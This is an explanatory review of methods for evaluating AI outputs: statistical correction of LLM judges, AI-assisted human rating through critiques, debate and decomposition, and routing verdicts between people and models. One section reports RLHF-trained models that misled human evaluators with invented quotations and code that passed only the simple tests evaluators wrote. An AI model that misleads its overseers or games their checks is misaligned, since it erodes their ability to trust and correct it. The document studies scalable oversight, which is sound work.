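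Shen and colleagues use the human labels to estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. In large samples, this is exactly as precise as PPI++. They then restrict each error rate to a range calculated from the human-labelled sample, wide enough to contain the true value with 75% probability. This prevents implausible error-rate estimates when there are few labels. The restriction reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to having 10% more human labels. Applying the method separately to groups with different judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

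The method introduces some bias, so the limit on unbiased estimates does not apply to it. If an evaluator instead fixed the error rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting bias would remain no matter how much data was collected, so restrictions of this kind suit small samples best. The tests used older and fairly weak models, such as Alpaca 7B, and the mathematical guarantees cover fixed error rates rather than ranges calculated from the same data.

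PPI++ with a fresh random sample for each model is therefore the sensible default for most evaluations. Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing a corrected score also report the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, whether the models shared a labelled sample, and which sources of uncertainty the final interval includes. If $J$ is close to zero, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than look for a correction that gives a clearer answer.

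## Helping human raters with AI critiques and debates

Prediction-powered inference can't correct errors in the human ratings it relies on, and collecting more ratings won't help much if people can't find the flaw in a long report or an unfamiliar program. One proposal is rater assistance, in which a model gives the rater evidence, a critique or an argument before they decide. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task.

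The AI that helps raters may be the same model that produced the output, or one that misses the same errors. Researchers therefore have to show that its help makes raters more accurate, not just faster or more confident.

### Testing help on questions with known answers

Such a test needs questions that the raters can't answer alone but someone else can. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a design known as sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts use the model to reach an answer without the experts' help, and the researchers then compare that answer with the experts' answer.

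In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants who simply chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better on MMLU and QuALITY than the model alone, and better than they did unaided. QuALITY consists of questions about long stories, which participants had limited time to read.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and found a less impressive explanation for part of the gain. On MMLU, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Many participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This raises accuracy even if nobody spots a model's mistake, but it helps less as models can correctly answer more of the questions their users can.

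Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions before and after questioning a model whose original answers were right on three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by repeating the model's original answers. A test of rater assistance therefore needs to compare assisted raters with both the person alone and the model alone.

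Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, so that the rater does worse than without it. To measure it, an evaluator can record each verdict before and after the help. If a share $a$ of the first verdicts is right, and the help corrects a share $g$ of the wrong verdicts but spoils a share $h$ of the right ones, the final accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)\,g$$

Help that improves a weak rater can therefore harm a strong one. If a rater is right 50% of the time without help, the help raises accuracy when the share of wrong verdicts it corrects is larger than the share of right verdicts it spoils. If a rater is right 80% of the time, the first share must be more than four times the second.

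### Critiques

The simplest kind of help is a critique, a list of possible flaws in an output. The rater decides which of them are real.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave raters critiques written by a model. These raters reported more flaws in about the same time and gave the answers lower ratings. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though the raters also found more serious ones. They edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms they used, which could mean that the criticisms were good or that the raters accepted them too easily. Because the critiques lowered ratings, scores from assisted and unassisted raters aren't comparable. An evaluator who introduces critiques between two versions of a model might wrongly conclude that the newer version is worse.

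*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to review code written by ChatGPT. It is hard to train a critic on ordinary code because nobody knows which bugs the critic has missed. Contractors therefore inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing critic overlooked the bug at least once in three attempts. Contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, noting whether each one reported the known bug, missed other serious problems, or raised trivial or invented ones. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

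CriticGPT found many more of the bugs inserted into code than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think some people could still outperform CriticGPT, but these reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used in practice.

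The critic also invented bugs. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one, much as a search that returns more results finds more of what is relevant and more of what isn't. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

$$s + \lambda m$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score, $m$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra comments are worth. Raising $\lambda$ produces longer critiques that find more real bugs and invent more false ones, and nobody has to retrain the critic. The study did not establish which setting is best for human raters.

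In another test, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. These teams wrote much more complete critiques than people did alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT, though still more than unaided people. For a given number of false or trivial complaints, the teams found more real problems than CriticGPT did at any setting. People mainly helped by deleting bad criticism and rarely added a problem that CriticGPT had missed.

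False alarms matter more when most outputs are good. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic reports 16 of the 20 but invents a serious bug in 24 of the 80 sound programs. A rater who believes every report will judge 72 programs correctly, while one who approves everything without reading will judge 80 correctly. The critiques improve accuracy only if the rater dismisses more than a third of the false alarms. CriticGPT's main tests used only code with known bugs, so they provide little evidence about how it would affect verdicts on sound code.

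McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and because critiques can lower ratings by themselves. Even so, the critic found serious faults that the first raters had missed. In the other three-quarters of cases, the reviewer didn't consider the reported problem serious, so a critic may be better at choosing which answers to recheck than at deciding their ratings.

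### Debate

A critique gives the rater one side of the case. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads both sides and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer they have assigned to it, which is right half the time.

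Early results with people were mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues' short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer QuALITY's questions. Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 by letting only the debaters read the story, and debate then beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement in 2024 with language models as debaters. Debate helped both human and LLM judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. In consultancy, though, stronger consultants made judges less accurate because, as Recchia and colleagues note, judges agreed with them more often.

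Much of this difference arises because the story is hidden from the judge. Suppose the question is why a character left home. A consultant defending the wrong reason can quote the one passage that supports it and leave out the page that contradicts it. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can quote the missing page. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

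If the judge can see everything the debaters can, an opponent has much less to reveal. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 across many tasks, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. According to Carro and colleagues, debate without hidden information didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. More recently, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate therefore seems best suited to outputs that draw on more material than the rater has time to read, such as an agent's report on hundreds of files. It seems less likely to help with a short proof that the rater has read in full but can't follow.

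Two newer experiments tested debate on people who already held opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o debaters or a GPT-4o consultant. The models could cite reference sources, so they again had information that the judges lacked.

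Carro and colleagues asked 507 participants, across five versions of the experiment, to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no special documents, but they probably knew far more about these subjects than the participants did.

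| Subject and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised accuracy in both experiments and consultancy didn't, but the debate result in the second experiment is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that left everyone unsure would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points. The percentages imply that the group had roughly 90 people, too few to confidently distinguish its final accuracy of 57.6% from guessing.

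The COVID-19 experiment had many more sessions, 448 for each method, and clearly shows over-reliance. Consultancy corrected 46% of the wrong first verdicts but reversed 31% of the right ones. Because 61% of the first verdicts were right, consultancy lowered overall accuracy slightly. When a consultant argued against a correct first verdict, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

However, a consultant that is wrong half the time is a much worse adviser than most real models. Rahman and colleagues found that people were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. If those rates held for a consultant that was right 70% of the time, people would be right about 70% of the time, the same as after a debate. They would do equally well by accepting everything the consultant said. So the experiment is good evidence that debate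 protects people from a misleading adviser, but it doesn't show that debate beats advice from a fairly reliable one.

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment is closer to ordinary use, because the participants knew the model was right most of the time but not always. The half who read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it ended at 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But they were clearly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with LLM judges when the model chose which answer to defend. Arguments for both sides may therefore be worth providing mainly where accepting a bad output does serious harm, even if average accuracy hardly changes.

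Carro and colleagues also tried combining several people's verdicts after a debate. Votes weighted by each person's confidence were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Verdicts held with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. But people were that confident in only 28% of their verdicts, so an evaluator who relied on these would need another way to judge the rest.

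LLM judges gained much less consistently than people. Among judges with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several of the stronger models changed little, probably because their training had already covered most of the facts. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a debate format's results with LLM judges will apply to people, or the reverse.

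Debate may also become less effective as models improve. Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight in 2025. Elasky and colleagues report that debate succeeded most often in that comparison for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the model. But every method succeeded less often as the model grew stronger.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

A rater who can't judge a whole output may be able to judge pieces of it. For a market report, one person could check that the cited sources exist, another that the figures match them, and a third that the conclusion follows from the figures. If a piece is still too hard, the rater can split it again or use a model's help to judge it, provided that people have checked that help in the same way. Repeating this until every piece is small enough for someone to check is called recursive evaluation. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed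 a version for training in which models trained on human feedback help people evaluate more capable models. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of such a process, and don't know when a further step would help.

Small errors add up when an output is checked part by part. Suppose an output has ten parts and each check is right 95% of the time. If one failed part rejects the whole output, a sound output will pass only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. A second person can recheck the parts that fail, so that a part counts as bad only if both reject it. If their mistakes are independent, 97.5% of sound outputs will pass, but the chance of catching a single bad part falls from 95% to about 90%.

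Like a rubric, a list of parts can leave out something important. When different people check different parts, they can also miss contradictions between those parts, so someone still has to read the whole output.

Recchia and colleagues tested a simple form of decomposition in their second experiment. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on the same kinds of subject as before, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check the answer. For a Lojban translation, these included the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options.

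Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After about 1,700 hours of research, neither group was more accurate than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* helps to interpret this failure by distinguishing checks that would pass a false claim even if done properly from checks that people do badly. For the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that at least one of the smaller questions was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but often fewer than half of the smaller questions were. Participants therefore had useful checks available, but they may have spent their time on the others or misread what they found. A shorter list with the decisive check first might have worked better.

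In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), splitting the work into subtasks beat both unaided people and AI alone on questions about long stories, although the AI answered nearly all the subtasks.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) has a model critique an answer and then critique that critique. People judge the later critiques instead of the answer, on the hypothesis that they can still judge criticism when the answer itself is too hard to judge. The study includes experiments in which people evaluate AI answers to tasks that the AI does better than an average person. Further critiques can expose a bad criticism, but if they all overlook the same error, they won't help the person judging them find it.

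### When the help misleads

The main objection to all these methods is that a persuasive model can make raters more confident and less accurate. Rahman and colleagues saw signs of this in people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session. Their confidence rose by 20 points after consultancy, about twice as much as after debate. Brier scores were also worse after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their confidence after consultancy was a worse guide to whether they were right than a constant 50% would have been.

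Training could make this problem worse. A commenter on Cotra's post objected that a model trained on human verdicts may learn to produce work that looks good to its supervisors without being good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that score well on an automatic stand-in for human approval.

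Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer QuALITY questions about stories and defend its answers, and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, a general one based on Arena votes and a specific one based on people's verdicts on such arguments. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple tests human evaluators tended to write. 35 freelancers and 10 engineering students judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes for each story question and 10 minutes for each program.

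| | Stories, general reward | Stories, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the specific reward, the evaluators did worse than random guessing between the two possible answers. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the three to five tests an evaluator had time to write but failed others. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

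Many researchers took this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training was far from ordinary. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the model saw fewer than 500 tokens of each during training. In about 87% of cases, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so they could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn anything except how to sound right.

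Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They didn't rerun the other two set-ups or the tests with people. In the programming experiment, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, but nobody has shown how much this affected the result.

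Wen and colleagues replied, in a LessWrong version of the critique, that cutting long inputs is common in training software. They had also deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This is reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't mention it and presented the training as standard practice. Given the criticism, the story experiments provide little evidence about normal training, but the finding that the trained models' wrong answers fooled people more often still stands. The two sides' results are also fairly consistent, because the model learned to persuade when the reward couldn't detect a wrong answer and learned to answer correctly when it could. A rise in human approval is therefore weak evidence of progress if the raters had no realistic way to check the outputs.

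The way raters have to record disagreement can also encourage over-reliance. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-suggested labels made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right value for every label they rejected, presumably because agreeing took less effort. People who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer of its errors. Evaluators can't easily hire for scepticism, but they can ask for a short reason with every verdict, so that approving an output takes as much work as rejecting it.

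Before using one of these methods on real outputs, an evaluator can test it on about 100 outputs with known verdicts, including some where the AI's help is persuasive but wrong. Raters should give one verdict before they see the help and another afterwards. It is most important to report accuracy separately for the cases where the help was wrong, because a method can raise average accuracy and still leave raters unable to catch the model's mistakes.

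## Splitting individual verdicts between people and models

Raters need time to use AI help, and that time is wasted on any output that an LLM judge would have marked correctly without them. Routing means deciding, for each output, whether to use a person's verdict or a judge's. The usual rule is to accept the judge's verdict when its confidence passes a threshold and to ask a person otherwise. The goal is to get each verdict right, whereas prediction-powered inference corrects an average without changing the individual verdicts. This matters when someone acts on single verdicts, for example by blocking an unsafe answer or adding a reply to a training set.

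### What routing can gain

Routing can beat both people and the judge only if they make different mistakes. Researchers use the word complementarity for the case where the combination is more accurate than either alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure the room for it with two quantities. Let $A$ be 1 when the model is right about an output and 0 when it is wrong, and let $H$ be the same for people. Then

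$$\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = \Pr(H=0, A=1)$$

The opportunity, $\Omega$, is the share of outputs on which people would correct a mistake by the model. The risk, $R$, is the share on which they would replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. A perfect router picks a correct verdict whenever either people or the model have one, so it is right on $\Pr(A=1) + \Omega$ of the outputs. Its lead in accuracy over the better of the two is the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$.

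Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 outputs correctly and people judge 75 correctly. Only people are right on 10 of the outputs, and only the model is right on 15. A router that always chose the correct judge when the two disagreed would get 90 verdicts right. A router that sends people 20 outputs, including 6 of the 10 that only they get right and 3 of the 15 that only the model gets right, would get 83. Sending people 20 random outputs would get 79 on average, slightly worse than using the model for everything. All of the gain therefore comes from identifying the outputs where the model is likely to be wrong and people right.

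### Measuring a judge's confidence

An evaluator can measure a model's confidence in a verdict by reading the probability the model assigns to it, asking the model to state its confidence as a number, or running the model several times and counting how often it gives the same verdict. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts with 80% confidence are right. But a model that reports 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and an evaluator still can't use its confidence to choose which verdicts to send to people, because it is the same for right and wrong verdicts.

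Routing needs a confidence score that is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. The standard measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Evaluators often recalibrate confidence with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples, or isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. Neither method ever reverses the order of two verdicts, so recalibration can't make a judge's confidence better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. It is useful mainly when a router has to compare the judge's confidence with a person's.

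*Trust or Escalate* (2025) compares several confidence measures using GPT-4-turbo, which judged pairs of chatbot answers and agreed with the human majority about 72% of the time. The paper's proposed method, Simulated Annotators, runs the judge five times, each time with five examples of one real person's preferences in the prompt. The confidence is the average probability across the runs. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and actual agreement.

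| Confidence measure | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Number stated by the judge | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Simulated Annotators with random preferences | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Simulated Annotators with real preferences | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Asking the judge to state its confidence as a number was almost useless. Simulated Annotators did much better, but most of the improvement remained when the examples were paired with random preferences. On these data, the main benefit seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating particular people. Evaluators who don't have individual raters' past verdicts could therefore still get most of the improvement.

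### Choosing a threshold that guarantees agreement

An obvious way to set the threshold is to find the point at which the judge matched people 90% of the time on a labelled sample. But the judge may have been lucky on that sample. *Trust or Escalate* instead chooses a threshold $\lambda$ for which

$$\Pr(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The evaluator counts the verdicts above a threshold and the disagreements among them, then calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is reasonably consistent with those counts. The threshold passes if that rate is no higher than $\alpha$. The evaluator starts with a strict threshold, lowers it in small steps, and keeps the last one before the first failure. Because the order is fixed beforehand, the evaluator can't try many thresholds and keep one that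 passed by luck.

Suppose the target is 90% agreement, and the evaluator accepts a 10% risk of choosing a threshold that falls short. If 200 verdicts in the sample are above a threshold, the threshold passes with up to 14 disagreements, or 7%. With 50 verdicts, it passes with at most one disagreement. With fewer than 22, it can't pass even if the judge agrees with people every time, so the evaluator has to start at a threshold that leaves enough verdicts to test.

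The method also works with a chain of judges. A cheap model judges each output first, and a more expensive one takes over if the cheap model's confidence is too low. If no model's confidence is high enough, the chain gives no verdict and a person can decide. The table shows results on pairs of summaries for a chain of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo.

| Target agreement | Measured agreement | Pairs the models judged |
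|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |

Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the chain met the 90% target 90.8% of the time. GPT-4-turbo alone, with a threshold taken directly from the labelled sample, met it only 47.5% of the time. These judges are old, and better ones should handle a larger share of the pairs.

The guarantee covers average agreement over all accepted verdicts, so the judge can still do badly on a particular subject. It applies only to outputs similar to those in the labelled sample, and it concerns agreement with people, who may be wrong. It does not cover the outputs left for people. *Trust or Escalate* reports that the chain tended to withhold a verdict on pairs that people found subjective, and one person's opinion is weak evidence of which output in such a pair is better.

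### Fact-checking with people and Gemini

The clearest success for routing comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict was the reference label.

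The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained for this task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times, and software discarded the runs with formatting errors, leaving about 33. The most common verdict became the final one, and the share of runs that gave it served as the confidence score.

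Crowdworkers from Prolific did their own research to check the same sentences, giving an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The table compares the crowdworkers' majority verdicts with the AI's, and its middle row can be derived from the other two.

| Sentences | AI | Majority of raters |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| 1,638 with AI confidence above 0.62 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
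| 280 with AI confidence of 0.62 or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |

On the 280 least certain sentences, the AI's accuracy fell by 32 percentage points and the raters' by only 11. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences gave about 30 more correct verdicts, which raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. People judged only 15% of the sentences, but each one took five or six ratings.

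Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it performed best on these same sentences, so the measured gain is slightly larger than it would be on new ones. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### Which help improved the raters' verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though it did worse than people on them. Of ten separate groups of about 72 raters each, one had no help and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 sentences, split by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

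| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and judgement | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Evidence alone helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgement helped more when the AI was right, but made raters less accurate than chance when it was wrong. The 45% figure follows from the others in its row. The gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, so an evaluator who looked only at average accuracy would have seen a small improvement and no harm.

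Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its judgement and confidence score without its reasoning. Showing the judgement alone seemed to have a similar effect, but this could have been chance. Showing two opposing AI arguments, or search results without selected quotations, made no measurable difference. Raters may have ignored the opposing arguments, which were twice as long as any other kind of help. Warning raters that the AI could be wrong didn't prevent over-reliance, and neither did offering them double pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

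The case for showing raters evidence alone is good but not conclusive. The overall advantage was statistically significant when tested by itself, but wouldn't be after a standard correction for testing nine kinds of help. Raters also took considerably longer with the evidence than they did unaided.

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to get enough ratings for majority verdicts. The majorities were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised total accuracy to 91.3%. However, this round was open to everyone from the earlier experiments, so many raters had already practised. The 89.3% result without help came from the first experiment.

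A later round suggests that practice explains much of the difference. Individual raters working without help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Routing these sentences to the raters' majority verdict gave a total accuracy of 90.3%, and adding the evidence raised it only to 90.5%. Showing raters everything the AI had produced, including its confidence, lowered individual accuracy on these sentences to 70.0%. This round had fewer ratings per sentence, so its totals aren't directly comparable with the earlier 91.3%. I would still attribute most of the improvement to routing and practice, and I think the evidence mainly helps new raters.

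### Two broader tests

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested routing, which sends each question to either people or a model, on a broader range of tasks than fact-checking single sentences, including questions about specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, and the majority vote of ordinary raters was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect router would have reached about 78%. The best router tested reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone. The study was too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

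The project also tested two ways of helping raters with the questions where the model was least confident. In one, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17 points on questions where the model's main answer was right, but by only 5 points on the others, and that smaller increase could be due to chance.

In the other method, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. A model then combined the answers. None of the verdicts on the test's 17 deception questions were correct. The model's smaller questions were about the subject of each conversation, such as gardening, and never about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

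Shi and colleagues adapted these methods for a much larger test, in which 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets chosen partly because models still made many mistakes on them. For example, raters decided whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a request. Three people judged each item without help, and their combined verdict was right 62.5% of the time.

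Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. The risk was 15.5% and the opportunity 12.7%, so a perfect router between Sonnet and people would have reached 78.0%. Pairing either model with people had more potential than pairing the two models. On the test items, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would have reached 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for a perfect choice between either model and people.

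Real routers achieved very little of this. Shi and colleagues tried three rules. One used whichever verdict had the higher confidence, another used the human verdict when the model's confidence was below a threshold, and the third used both confidence scores to predict which source would be right. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, recalibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using only the people or only the model, whichever was more accurate.

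That average is a strict standard because it compares the router with the better of people and the model on each dataset, and an evaluator wouldn't know beforehand which was better. Over the whole test set, choosing the more confident of Sonnet and the unaided raters was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The gain is small but statistically significant.

### How help reduced the opportunity

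Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short explanation. Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares each kind of help with the same model's own verdicts. The opportunity with help and the accuracy when the model was right were calculated from the published figures.

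| Raters | Overall accuracy | Model right | Model wrong | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 12.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 7.1% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 13.2% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 8.0% |

Gemini's help raised raters' overall accuracy by two points, but they corrected far fewer of Gemini's mistakes, which made them less useful to combine with it. A perfect router could have reached 76.6% accuracy by combining Gemini with unaided raters, but only about 71% with raters Gemini had helped.

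In one case, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters correctly called the second message deceptive. Sonnet's candidate answers included both "deceptive" and "not deceptive", each with an explanation, and two of the three raters who saw them chose "not deceptive". On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time.

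These comparisons are less certain than they look in the table. The groups took part in separate studies, and the records don't show that raters were randomly assigned to groups. The models also prepared the help without web search, which may be why Sonnet's candidate answers lowered accuracy on a set of factual questions by 26 points. But corrections fell by similar amounts with both models, which matches what happened when DeepMind's raters saw the AI's judgement and reasoning.

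### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks, because routing worked best on factual questions in the broader tests too. On the factual dataset FACTS Search, Sonnet was right on 81.2% of questions and people on 80.4%, while the best routing rule reached 86.2%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3% on questions from the same source. When Shi and colleagues paired people with Gemini, which was already right on 89.2% of the factual questions, routing added at most 0.4 percentage points.

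A model that can't find a fact may give different answers on different runs, so low agreement between runs is a useful warning. But on questions of safety and deception, the model is often wrong in the same way every time. When Shi and colleagues used agreement between runs as the confidence measure, the router failed to use 39 human corrections on unsafe robot tasks because Sonnet's answers were unanimous. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, every confidence measure had an AUROC of about 0.5 on the deception questions, no better than guessing.

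Shi and colleagues also tried having a language model read each question and decide whether a person or the AI should answer it. On the three datasets about safety and deception, this method and the one based on agreement between runs both missed the same 59% of the available human corrections, so switching between them would not recover most of the corrections that matter for safety. On the other five datasets, both missed only 3% or 4%.

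The results also depend on how each study chose its data and thresholds. DeepMind's sentences came from ordinary chatbot use, and the AI was confident about a large majority of them and right on 92% of those. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets where models struggled, so confident verdicts were less trustworthy. They also set their thresholds on separate items from several datasets at once, whereas Jain and colleagues tuned one threshold on the same sentences they used to report their results.

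The results on AI help conflict less than they seem to, because the only kind that worked at DeepMind was evidence without an answer, and neither of the broader tests tried it. Both showed raters possible answers. Nobody has yet shown that evidence alone would preserve people's corrections on deception or safety tasks.

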